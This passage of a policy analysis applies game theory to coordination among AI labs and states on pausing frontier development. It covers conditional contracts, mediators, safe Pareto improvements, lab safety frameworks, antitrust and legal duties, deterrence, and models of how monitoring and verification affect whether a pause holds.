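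## Coordination that does not depend on predicting rivals

A lab that can't forecast its rivals' next moves can make its own move depend on theirs. It can do this through a conditional commitment, a promise that binds only if specified others make the same promise. Economists call the contractual form an assurance contract. The crowdfunding site Kickstarter uses a version in which backers pay only if a project attracts enough pledges. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that AI agents that run AI companies could promise not to build systems above certain capability thresholds without sufficient safeguards, if others promise the same.

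### A pause that binds only if everyone signs

In the pausing game with five labs, a lab that races gets 4, and a lab that pauses gets 10 if all five pause and 0 otherwise. Suppose a contract obliges the labs to pause if all five sign it. If any lab refuses, the contract is void and every lab races and gets 4. If q is the chance that all four rivals sign, signing is worth 10q + 4(1 − q) = 4 + 6q, and refusing is worth 4. Signing is never worse than refusing, so a lab no longer needs to believe there is at least a 0.4 chance that all its rivals will pause. It only has to know that it prefers a joint pause to a joint race, and to trust that someone will enforce the contract.

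The contract also works in the prisoner's dilemma, where a lab gets 12 by racing while the others pause. A lab that refuses to sign doesn't get the 12, because its refusal voids the contract and the others race too.

Still, if at least two labs refuse, none of them gains by signing alone, so there is also an equilibrium in which nobody signs. Even a small cost can then deter a lab from signing. If legal advice costs each signatory 0.1, signing is worthwhile only if 6q > 0.1, or q is above about 0.02. That threshold is far below 0.4, but a lab that is sure one rival will refuse still won't sign. In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a remedy in which the organiser pays everyone who signed if the contract fails. If a government offered 0.5, a signatory would get 4.4 after legal costs if the contract failed and 9.9 if it succeeded. Both are better than 4, and the government would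 pay nothing if all five signed.

In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic says it expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. This comes close to a conditional commitment, but it is an expectation rather than a promise, and there is no contract for the other developers to sign. Anthropic adds that a credible pause would have to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, calls the proposal "an extremely complex process of AI arms control".

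American competition law might also forbid such a contract. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) explains that courts ordinarily condemn agreements between competitors to limit output, whatever the reasons for them. He discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a lab pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other labs pause work on similar models until it is safe to resume. If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is small, but each must still guess what the others will do. A formal agreement removes the need to guess but carries the highest legal risk.

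Felstead's longer paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), covers a compromise in which each lab signs a separate agreement with the same outside auditor, promising to pause if the auditor reports that the lab's own model, or another developer's, has failed. This is easier to defend in court, though one company's failure still limits another's output. The commitments, notification duties and penalties that make a pause more likely to hold are also what a court would look for as proof of an unlawful agreement.

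### Holdouts, outsiders, newcomers and cheats

When a contract needs all five signatures, each lab can veto it. If each lab independently has a 90% chance of signing, the contract has only a 59% chance of taking effect. A lab can decide whether to sign without knowing that figure, but a government counting on the pause needs to know it.

Requiring fewer signatures removes the veto, but labs must again predict what their rivals will do. Suppose the contract takes effect with four signatures, and that when four labs pause and one races, the four get 6 each and the racer gets 12. If exactly three rivals sign, a lab's own signature brings the contract into force and raises its payoff from 4 to 6. If all four rivals sign, it gets 10 by signing too and 12 by staying out. So it should sign only if it thinks exactly three rivals are more likely to sign than all four. If the rivals decide independently,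 it should sign only when each has *less* than an 80% chance of signing.

Outsiders cause a similar problem. Suppose all five labs sign, but a sixth developer in another country might keep racing. If that would make the pause worthless, the pause's expected value is 10 times the chance that the outsider also stops, and the threshold of 0.4 applies again. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) therefore says that all states able to host frontier development would probably have to sign.

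Signatories could instead keep the right to resume if an outsider gets too close, but they would then want to know how long they have. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of AI agreements, a leader can pause alone for about 12 months before a follower overtakes it. That figure is more an assumption than a finding, because the model starts the follower six months behind and sets its catch-up time to 12 months.

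A contract between five named labs wouldn't bind a company that their former employees founded a year later. A limit on the computing power used in training would cover newcomers, but *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* points out that better data and algorithms would keep improving models below the limit. The signatories would need to forecast algorithmic progress to know how long the limit would hold capabilities down.

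Finally, a signatory might keep training in secret. Anthropic warns that whoever continues while others pause could take the lead, and that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. In the prisoner's dilemma, a lab gains 2 by cheating, so a fine of 3 deters it only if the chance of getting caught is above two thirds. That chance depends on how well others can verify compliance.

### Advice from a mediator

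A trusted mediator can coordinate players without binding them. Suppose two labs must each decide whether to release a risky model this quarter or hold it back. If only one releases, its payoff is 7 and the other's is 2. If both hold back, each gets 6, and if both release, each gets 0. Without a mediator, they might play the mixed equilibrium, in which each releases with probability one third and has an expected payoff of 4.67.

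A mediator instead picks one of three plans at random: only the first lab releases, only the second does, or neither does. It tells each lab only its own part. A lab told to release knows that its rival will hold back, so it gets 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. A lab told to hold back knows that its rival is equally likely to release or to hold back. It expects (2 + 6) / 2 = 4 from obeying and (0 + 7) / 2 = 3.5 from releasing. Both therefore follow the advice, and each gets 5 on average. The game theorist Robert Aumann introduced this idea, the correlated equilibrium, in 1974. In a correlated equilibrium, no player gains by disobeying the advice if the others obey.

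Each lab has to trust the mediator and expect its rival to obey. Expecting obedience is easier than forecasting the rival's reasoning, because the rival gains by obeying. But if both labs ignore the mediator, they face the original game again, with its several equilibria. The mediator must also know the payoffs. If releasing alone is really worth 9, a lab told to hold back expects 4.5 from releasing, which is more than it expects from obeying, so it disobeys.

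Correlated equilibria are easier to compute than Nash equilibria. When players randomise separately, the chance of a joint outcome is the product of their individual probabilities, so finding a Nash equilibrium means solving for unknowns that are multiplied together. A mediator can set the probability of each joint outcome directly. The conditions for players to obey the mediator are then weighted sums of those probabilities, which linear programming handles quickly. Five labs with three options each give 243 probabilities and 30 conditions. With many players, the list of outcomes becomes too long to write down, but Papadimitriou and Roughgarden found a fast method for many games that have a compact description.

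Players can do without the mediator if they play often enough. Hart and Mas-Colell showed that when players shift towards options they regret not having used, the frequencies of their joint moves approach the set of correlated equilibria.

### Guarantees when play never settles

A planner can sometimes put a lower bound on the results of a game without knowing what any player will do. In the pausing game, a lab that always races gets 4 every round. Any lab that does at least as well over time as its best fixed option therefore averages at least 4, however erratic its moves. Five such labs together average at least 20 per round, out of a possible 50.

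Tim Roughgarden proved in 2009 that many such bounds also hold in games where no option has a guaranteed payoff. Suppose ten labs repeatedly choose among ten centres that test models, and each waits as many weeks as there are labs at its centre. Their waits add up to 10 weeks if each chooses a different centre, and 100 weeks if they all choose the same one.

Each lab would have a new wait if it alone switched to the centre it would use in the best arrangement. For waits of this kind, these new waits add up to at most 5/3 of the best total plus 1/3 of the current total. Labs that do at least as well as their best fixed option also do at least as well as they would by switching this way. Their average total wait T is therefore at most (5/3) × 10 + T/3, so T is at most 25 weeks. This holds even if the labs' choices cycle or become chaotic.

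Such bounds suit frequent decisions with modest stakes because they limit an average over many rounds. A catastrophe in an AI race could end the game in a single round. In the pausing game, the guaranteed 20 is also what the labs get if they all race forever, so the bound doesn't rule out the outcome a planner wants to avoid.

### Agreements that help however the game would have ended

All five labs in the pausing game like the joint pause best, so they can easily agree on it, but players who want different outcomes may reject every compromise. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives the example of two countries that both want a desert with oil. Each can send its army to demand the desert or use the army only for defence. If only one country demands the desert, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1, and if both do,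 they go to war and each gets −3. A country that expects to get the desert will refuse to settle for 1, and a country that doesn't expect to get it may claim that it does.

Suppose each country leaves the decision to an expert commission. The two parliaments could agree to raise no armies and to let the commissions choose only whether their leaders demand the desert. They would also tell the commissions to treat competing demands as if they were as bad as war. The commissions would then face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices. But where those choices would have led to war, the leaders would now only make competing demands, an outcome actually worth 1 to each country instead of −3. The value of every other outcome would stay the same.

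Oesterheld and Conitzer call such a change a safe Pareto improvement, because it leaves no player worse off whatever would have happened in the original game. If each commission would have demanded the desert a quarter of the time, the agreement prevents a war one time in 16 and raises each country's expected payoff by 0.25. If they would never have fought, the agreement doesn't change either country's payoff.

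The agreement assumes that players avoid options that are worse whatever the others do, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. It also relies on each commission really treating a diplomatic clash as a disaster, which outsiders can't easily check. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) describes a method that doesn't require checking anyone's motives. The players first promise which real actions they will take for each possible pair of moves. They then write their moves on slips of paper and reveal them together. Anyone can see afterwards whether they kept the promise.

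A later paper, *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026), also allows payments. It uses a version of Chicken, a game in which two players each dare or swerve, and disaster follows if both dare. In this version, player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 a payoff of 0. Player 2 would never concede unprompted, because swerving is always better for it. The table shows the payoffs to players 1 and 2.

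| What the players choose | Original game | Game with slips and payments |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 dares, player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 swerves, player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the slips have player 1 daring and player 2 swerving, player 2 really concedes and receives 3 of the 8 from player 1. If both slips dare, a public lottery decides whether they crash or both swerve, and the average payoff is −2. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players have the same reasons as before to dare or swerve, and neither can end up with less.

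The players can also leave the forecasting to an outside investor. In ordinary Chicken, without the option to concede, a crash leaves the two players with 24 less in total than any other outcome. They can agree that if both slips are marked "dare", they will avoid the crash but pay the 24 they save to the investor. Each player still ends up with −9 in that case, so its incentives don't change. The investor buys this claim in advance, and the players split the price whatever happens. Only the investor has to estimate the chance that both dare. If each player dares one time in six, the claim is worth 24/36, or about 0.67.

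Choosing between several safe improvements can start a dispute. In tests on random two-player games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments made improvements more common and larger, but tended to make bargaining over them harder. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns against commitments that are too rigid and recommends research on AI systems that can renegotiate them fairly. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) builds renegotiation into the programs that play the game. If their default moves would produce a wasteful outcome, the programs switch to an outcome that is better for both players.

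Labs hardly need these methods to decide whether to pause, because the simple contract already gives every lab in the pausing game its best result. The methods could help with questions where labs want opposite things, such as who may train the next large model first when a pause ends.

### Rules for players with unknown beliefs

People who design auctions and voting rules often try to make honesty the best policy whatever the other participants do. Suppose five labs agree to pause but want pauses of 0, 1, 3, 6 and 12 months. If they take the average of their requests, the pause is 4.4 months, and the lab that wants 1 month can shorten it to 4.2 by asking for 0. If they take the median, the pause is 3 months. That lab can't shorten it by asking for 0, and asking for more than 3 would only lengthen it. As long as each lab prefers results closer to its own wish, honesty is a dominant strategy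 under the median rule, meaning that it is best whatever the others ask for.

Few rules have this property. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if voters may rank three or more possible results in any order, every voting rule sometimes rewards a voter for ranking dishonestly, unless one voter alone decides the result.

People also overlook dominant strategies. In 2017 the economist Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard. A rule is obviously strategy-proof if the worst outcome of the right action is at least as good as the best outcome of any other. The contract that needs all five signatures meets this standard if signing is free, because a lab gets at least 4 if it signs and at most 4 if it refuses. In Li's experiments, people made fewer mistakes in an auction that met the standard than in one that didn't, even though honesty was the dominant strategy in both.

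The contract also suits players who think only a step or two ahead. A level-1 lab, which races in the original pausing game, sees a 1/16 chance that all four rivals will sign. Signing is then worth about 4.4, so the lab signs, and labs at higher levels sign too. Level-k mechanism design is the study of rules that work for such players. Geoffroy de Clippel, Rene Saran and Roberto Serrano found that if a rule has to work whatever level-0 players do, designers face nearly the same limits as in ordinary theory.

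Dominant strategies often don't exist when one lab's private information matters to another, for example when a test at one lab reveals a danger they all share. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris developed robust mechanism design for cases where the designer doesn't know what participants believe about each other. Under a typical rule of this kind, each lab does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others know, as long as they report honestly too. A lab then doesn't have to guess what its rivals have discovered, but it does have to trust their reports.

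### Plans that do acceptably in many futures

A lab or government acting alone can look for a plan that never does very badly. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed a method for this called robust decision-making. Analysts test a plan in hundreds or thousands of simulated futures, look for the conditions in which it does badly, and revise it. They often compare plans by regret, the gap between a plan's result and the best result available in the same future.

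The table applies this to a lab with four rivals. It adds a trial pause, in which the lab stops for a month and extends the pause only if all its rivals have stopped too. The example treats the lost month as a loss of 1 if any rival has not.

| Plan | All four rivals pause | At least one races | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Pause whatever happens | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Trial pause | 10 | 3 | 1 |

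The trial pause has the smallest regret, and it is better than racing if the chance that all four rivals pause is above about 14%. A planner can be confident that the chance is above 14% without being able to tell 30% from 70%. The result depends on the lab being able to see within a month what its rivals are doing. If that took long enough for the loss from falling behind to reach 4, the trial would be no better than an unconditional pause.

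In robust planning, planners list possible futures instead of estimating how likely each one is. They can still leave out the future that happens, as planners in 1962 might have left Soviet missiles in Cuba off their list.

### Safety rules at the labs

Many labs have adopted if-then commitments, in which they state what they will do if a model reaches a given level of capability. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a model that can help novices build weapons of mass destruction would trigger stronger security, limits on use and real-time monitoring. In 2025 several developers applied extra safeguards because they could not rule out that new models had crossed such thresholds. To follow these commitments, a lab needs to know only what its own model can do.

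Keeping the rule is harder. In May 2024, twenty companies promised at a summit in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the twenty had not published the safety frameworks they had promised, including all three Chinese signatories. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve companies on their policies for halting development when controls fall short. None scored above 50%, and eight scored 25% or less.

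Some of these rules subtly depend on what rivals do. According to the same evaluation, Meta promises to stop development if its safeguards fail, but only for models that would "uniquely enable" a threat. If a competitor has already released a model with the same dangerous ability, Meta's model no longer meets that condition, so the promise doesn't apply. An outsider who wants to know whether Meta will stop therefore has to forecast competitors' releases, even though Meta doesn't.

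OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company relax its safeguards after a rival's less careful release, but only under certain conditions. OpenAI must first judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reports that critics objected to this clause when it appeared.

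The last condition stops two labs with the same clause from repeatedly weakening their safeguards in response to each other, because each has to keep its safeguards stronger than the other's. But both could weaken them to just above the level of a third lab that has no such rule, so the least careful developer can determine how far the others drop. The condition about overall risk also requires some prediction, since relaxed safeguards at OpenAI might lead other labs to relax theirs.

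The same framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a model that reaches a "Critical" level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. For AI that improves itself, one sign of that level is that a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI can measure this without information about rivals, although the clause on competitors also covers Critical systems.

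### Legal duties

A law can make restraint the best choice whatever rivals do. In the prisoner's dilemma between two labs, a fine of 5 for racing cuts the payoff from racing against a paused rival from 12 to 7, below the 10 from pausing as well. It cuts the payoff from racing against a racing rival from 4 to −1, below the 0 from pausing alone. Pausing is then a dominant strategy, so neither lab needs to predict what the other will do. With a fine of 3, each lab does best by matching its rival, so it still needs to predict whether the rival will pause or race.

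Felstead considers a law the cleanest answer to the antitrust problem as well, since a company that stops because the law requires it to is not conspiring with its competitors. But he thinks Congress is unlikely to pass one soon. OpenAI argued in June 2026 that democratic governments should set the rules and that no single lab should decide the pace, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By November, Amodei had proposed legislation with five elements, including audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent fully automated self-improvement.

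The European Union's AI Act already imposes some duties of this kind. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents, whatever their competitors do, but it does not require them to pause.

Companies covered by the same law don't need to predict each other's moves, but lawmakers still have to judge whether developers abroad will use the delay to catch up and whether companies will move their training elsewhere. Amodei himself opposes stopping development entirely, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

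### Threats of sabotage

Deterrence depends on prediction more than any other approach here. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a regime they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which no state would try to dominate through AI because each would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals would begin with cyberattacks and, if those failed, strike data centres.

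Suppose a sprint to superintelligence is worth 20 to a state if it succeeds and −10 if a rival sabotages it. The state holds back only if it thinks the chance of successful sabotage is above two thirds. To sabotage the sprint, the rival has to notice it in time, decide to attack, and succeed. If the state thinks each step is 80% likely given the ones before, the chance of all three is 51%, so it sprints.

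The state making the threat must also predict whether its rival would retaliate. If sabotage would prevent a loss of 30 but retaliation would cause a loss of 50, carrying out the threat is worthwhile only when the chance of retaliation is below 60%. The rival has to estimate how the threatening state will judge that chance, and a mistake on either side could start a war. Better monitoring would help a state notice a sprint, but it would reveal less about whether a government would dare to attack.

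### How much prediction each approach needs

| Approach | What participants must know or trust | How it fails | Prediction of rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract that needs every signature | Their own payoffs, and that someone will enforce it | Holdouts, outsiders, cheating | Almost none to sign, more to rely on it |
| Contract that needs most signatures | How many others will sign | Labs stay out and benefit anyway | High |
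| Mediator's advice | That the mediator is honest and others will listen | The mediator misjudges the payoffs | Low |
| Welfare bounds | That players learn over many rounds | Few rounds, or harm that nobody can undo | None of particular moves |
| Safe Pareto improvement | That players treat games with the same structure alike | Disputes over which improvement to choose | Low |
| Rule with a dominant strategy | Their own wishes | Wishes of a kind the rule can't handle | None |
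| Robust plan | A list of possible futures | A future missing from the list | A range, without odds |
| If-then commitment | What their own model can do | The company weakens or drops it | None |
| OpenAI's clause on rivals | What others have released | The least careful lab sets the floor | Low, mainly of side effects |
| Legal duty | What the law requires | Developers beyond its reach | None for companies, some for lawmakers |
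| Threatened sabotage | How a rival reads threats and responds to attack | Disbelief or escalation | Very high |

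## Making rivals easier to predict through disclosure and verification

A joint pause, a trial pause and a contract that every lab signs all depend on someone being able to check whether a lab has stopped. A rival's predictability therefore depends partly on what it lets others see. If a lab opens its training records to an inspector, its competitors can predict it better without improving their theories of its behaviour. Game theorists have worked out when such openness helps and have found cases where it does harm.

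### When news of a stop arrives late

In *Racing to Ruin*, labs that learn immediately when a rival stops never push the frontier past a ceiling. Fudenberg and Koh then add a random monitoring delay, which is the time between a rival's action and the moment others learn of it. News of a stop is always true, but a lab that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has stopped without anyone noticing yet.

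When monitoring is slow, a lab that stops first loses ground to its rival during the delay, and the danger continues because the rival is still racing. If the delay is long enough, stopping first is never worthwhile, and racing forever becomes an equilibrium that ends in disaster. Equilibria in which both labs stop still exist, so slow monitoring makes endless racing possible but not inevitable.

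In one of the paper's numerical examples, racing causes a disaster at a rate of 1 per unit of time, which is a 63% chance in the first year if the unit is a year. If stopping together is worth 10, racing forever is worth about 1.2. Endless racing is then an equilibrium only if a rival takes more than 15 years on average to learn that a lab has stopped. At that delay, the rival has only a one in 16 chance of learning about the stop before a disaster, but racing is so bad that this chance is enough to make stopping first worthwhile. If the labs were less patient and discounted the future at 100% a year instead of 10%, the longest average delay at which stopping first is worthwhile would fall to 18 months.

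With faster monitoring, both labs eventually stop in this example, but each would rather stop second. If news takes a month on average, stopping second is worth about 0.54 more than stopping first, but each lab loses about 0.60 for every month that both keep racing. A lab that holds out much longer than the monitoring delay therefore loses more than it could gain. If news takes a week, the advantage of stopping second falls to 0.14, about what each lab loses from one more week of racing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, under fairly general conditions, the expected overshoot past the ceiling shrinks in proportion to the delay once monitoring is fast enough.

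Anthropic took about a month to disclose that it had paused some training in the summer of 2026. That delay would be short in the example, where stops are permanent. But Anthropic's pause lasted only several weeks, so a competitor that wanted to join it would have had little or no time left.

### Doubts about whether a rival would ever stop

Fast news is of little use if the rival ignores it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a chance that the rival is "crazy", meaning that it never stops, no matter what it learns. This could be a lab whose chief executive thinks the danger is imaginary. In their model, trust is the probability each lab assigns to its rival being rational.

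Rational labs can stop racing in two ways. Both can stop on a known date without waiting for proof, or one can stop first and the other can follow when it hears. With a known date, each lab is tempted to keep racing until it confirms that its rival has stopped. Faster news strengthens this temptation by shortening the wait, and if both labs wait, neither stops. For a lab considering whether to stop first, faster news has only benefits, because a rational rival will follow sooner.

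The paper divides trust into three ranges. When trust is low, the labs race forever in every equilibrium. When it is intermediate, stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria. When it is high, a lab gains by stopping first if its rival is likely to keep racing, which limits how often two rational labs can race forever.

The table uses the same example and assumes that each lab gives its rival an 8.3% chance of being rational. The thresholds are this low because racing is so dangerous in the example.

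| Average monitoring delay | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first | Result at 8.3% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 7.5% | 24% | Stopping together and endless racing are both equilibria |
| 1 year | 12% | 11% | Endless racing is the only outcome |
| 6 months | 18% | 7.9% | Stopping first can pay, so endless racing is no longer certain |

Cutting the delay from three years to one eliminates the equilibrium in which the labs stop together. Cutting it below about seven months makes early stopping possible again, but with one lab leading and the other following. With a six-month delay and 8.3% trust, the paper's formula guarantees only that two rational labs race forever at most 90% of the time. Raising trust to 50% lowers that limit to below 1%.

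A government that pays for slightly better monitoring between rivals who deeply distrust each other could therefore make a pause less likely. Monitoring also cannot fully replace trust. In the example, if trust is below about 5%, endless racing is the only outcome, even if rivals learn of each other's moves instantly.

### Progress hidden inside a lab

A lab can also cheat on an agreement by improving an unreleased model. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh examine two labs that have been advancing in step with a safety threshold. Each sees the other's progress only when a model comes out, after a fixed lag. A lab that secretly speeds up can build a lead throughout that lag before its rival responds, and the rival never catches up.

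In the example with a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.40 per unit of current profit and open racing 0.345. Secret racing is worth 0.38 if it stays hidden for 0.3 units of time and 0.41 if it stays hidden for 1. Pacing is sustainable only if secret racing is detected within about 0.61 units of time. If the hazard is 0.6, that limit falls to about 0.09, because a cheat has less to fear. At a hazard of 1 or more, pacing is sustainable however long detection takes, though joint racing also remains an equilibrium.

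Labs may benefit from a binding commitment to reveal internal progress before release. Fudenberg and Koh suggest doing this through an evaluator, such as METR, that works inside the lab. The evaluator would have to report to the rival as well as to the public authorities, because the rival's response is what deters cheating.

### When knowing a rival's position adds danger

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that knowing a rival's capabilities can make a race more dangerous. It builds on *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 model in which competitors give up safety for speed. The newer model has two states whose success also depends on luck, and it uses "decisiveness" to mean how reliably the faster state wins.

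Suppose the faster state always wins, a safe victory is worth 1, and a safe victory by the rival is worth only 0.1. If both capabilities are public, a leader ahead by 0.9 or more can stay in front without cutting safety. A leader with a smaller lead has to cut safety to stay in front, accepting a 50% risk of disaster if it is ahead by 0.45 and a 90% risk if it is ahead by 0.09. If each state knows only its own capability, it can't tell when the race is this close. With capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, the paper's strategies imply an average risk of 38% when capabilities are public and 30% when they are private.

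The result reverses when luck matters more. In the example Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public information is more dangerous only when decisiveness is above 6. At that level, a state ahead by 0.1 after its safety choice wins about 65% of the time, and one ahead by 0.5 wins 95% of the time. Below 6, closely matched states gain less from cutting safety, and a state that can see it is far behind has little reason to gamble. The 2016 model in which information raises the danger is the extreme case where the faster competitor always wins.

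The historical cases in the paper illustrate the model but do not test it. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without setting off a race, whereas the public launch of Sputnik led the United States to speed up a satellite programme it had neglected. Emery-Xu and colleagues also blame the American missile build-up on the mistaken belief that the Soviet Union was ahead. But the United States discovered the mistake in 1961, when it had only 40 intercontinental missiles, and still went on to have more than 1,000 by 1965, so correct information either came too late or was not enough to prevent the build-up.

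### Disclosing a lead and disclosing a stop

The models reach different conclusions because they give the players different information and different chances to respond. In Emery-Xu's model, states learn how capable their rival is and choose a level of safety that they cannot change later. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, labs learn what their rival has done and can still respond by stopping. Information about capabilities is most dangerous when rivals are close, a small lead decides the race, and nobody can slow down in response. News that one lab has stopped helps when its rivals can still respond and are willing to.

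Publishing capabilities is a worse idea when rivals are close, as the leading AI labs are, but these labs can change course. People disagree about how decisive a small lead would be. A lead built on more computing power is probably more decisive than one that depends on finding a new method. Arbel and Tokson doubt that any lead in AI would last.

A single disclosure can reveal both how far ahead a lab is and whether it has stopped development. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, for example, labs catch a cheat by noticing that its capability is higher than it should be. An evaluator could try to confirm a stop without revealing the size of the lead by certifying that a lab has started no large training run since a given date, while keeping its test scores private. Rivals might still guess at the lead, since a lab that is well ahead risks less by stopping.

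*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) examines this kind of guess. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. The warning helped defenders, but it also showed competitors that Anthropic had a model capable of finding such flaws. OpenAI soon expanded its programme to give trusted users access to cybersecurity tools, though Ding notes that public records can't show whether the warning caused this. A clearer case is OpenAI's work on the equations of fluid flow, which it says it began within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

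In Ding's model, a lab that has proof of a danger decides whether to publish it, and a rival then decides whether to speed up. To illustrate the effect of paying labs to publish with invented numbers, suppose 60% of labs with such proof are advanced, and the rival speeds up only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the lab is advanced. If the rival speeds up, an advanced lab loses 2 and a lab that isn't advanced loses 1. A lab gains 1 from publishing, minus a preparation cost that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10.

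In equilibrium, advanced labs publish 5% of the time and other labs 7.5%, so half of all warnings come from advanced labs. The rival speeds up after a quarter of the warnings. If a subsidy doubles the value of publishing, warnings double and the rival speeds up after half of them, so it speeds up four times as often overall. Half of the warnings still come from advanced labs, so a regulator who studied only the warnings would not notice that the race had intensified.

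Ding finds that adding a confidential channel can sharply reduce how often a public warning speeds up a rival. In the model, if a lab's only reward for warning others is a lower chance of an accident that would also hurt it, its warnings reduce the total risk even after counting the rival's response, so the model doesn't imply that labs should keep quiet.

### What outsiders could learn in 2026

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish their safety frameworks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours. California exempts incident reports from its public records law. This protects labs from the inferences Ding describes, but also means competitors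 learn little from the reports. Neither law requires a lab to announce that it has stopped or resumed training.

Outside evaluators can see more, but rivals may not learn what they saw until weeks later. METR's report on the risks of AI agents that labs use internally covered February and March 2026 and came out on 19 May, at least seven weeks after the events it described. Even if an evaluator inside a lab learned of a halted training run the same day, rivals would find out only when the evaluator was free to tell them.

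| Instrument | What it reveals | How fast | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks | What a lab promises to do at each level of danger | When the lab publishes or revises one | Whether the lab keeps its promises |
| Incident reports to a state | Serious failures, mostly to officials | 24 hours to 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York from 2027 | Most details from rivals, and any pause in training |
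| Outside evaluators | What internal models can do and how fast a lab is progressing | Weeks or months for a public report | Future plans, and labs that admit no evaluators |
| Observation of data centres | Roughly how much computing power a lab will have | Often months before a site opens | What the chips are used for |
| Inspections of data centres | Whether declared chips are training a model | Immediately if inspectors stay on site | Undeclared chips and new algorithms |

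Computing power is the easiest of these to see from outside, but it is an unreliable sign of capability. California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A monitor looking only for training runs above that size would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026, according to figures Jared Kaplan gave in December. A data centre also looks much the same from outside whether its chips are training a new model or serving customers, so a lab could stop training without any visible change.

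### Checking a pause between countries

A pause between the United States and China would need stronger checks, because neither government would accept the other's word. Most proposals start by counting chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes agreements that set a threshold above which a country would have enough computing power to break the rules. Inspectors would have to account for all computing power above that threshold, using tools such as chip tracking and site visits. The analysis covers specialised AI chips but leaves open whether consumer graphics cards could also be used to cheat.

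Much of the technology that would make verification quick and discreet is missing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists tools that do not yet exist in a form governments could rely on, including meters built into chips and mathematical proofs that a training run followed the rules. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), concludes that until remote monitoring matures, countries would probably have to keep inspectors on site or switch the chips off. It adds that monitoring will become harder the longer AI advances before an agreement.

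Counting chips does not reveal better algorithms, which can advance while large training runs are on hold. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on the research itself, including whistleblowers, search warrants, reviews of training code and ordinary spying. Some are not ready for use, and Scher warns that some may prove undesirable. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July asked the US government to support international work on such tools because the world did not yet have them. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the statement and valued it partly because it helped create common knowledge that coordination might be necessary, meaning that each lab would know the others knew this too.

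Monitoring that is good enough at the start of a pause may not stay good enough. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, both countries keep adding chips during a pause, so a country that secretly resumes development can reach the frozen frontier sooner the longer the pause has lasted. In the paper's example, a follower needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but two years in, it needs only 5.7. The less time there is to respond, the more monitoring is needed to deter cheating. After about 19 months, the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to the countries, and voluntary cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, while doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. These dates depend on assumed payoffs and on computing power doubling every six months, but it is plausible that a pause becomes harder to sustain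 over time. A pause of several years would therefore need monitoring that improves as it goes on.

The example counts only the financial cost of monitoring. The paper notes Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a country's security. An inspector who can read training code well enough to confirm a pause may also be able to copy it, so stronger proof may expose more to theft. The draft treaty therefore proposes less intrusive checks at the most sensitive sites, which would make the agreement easier to accept but might make cheating there harder to detect.

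In September 2026, the White House took steps toward a more modest measure, a hotline with China. It would let either government quickly tell the other about an AI incident, but it would not prove that a lab had stopped. It may still build some trust, which Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests is needed before better monitoring can help.

### Antitrust law and the exchange of plans

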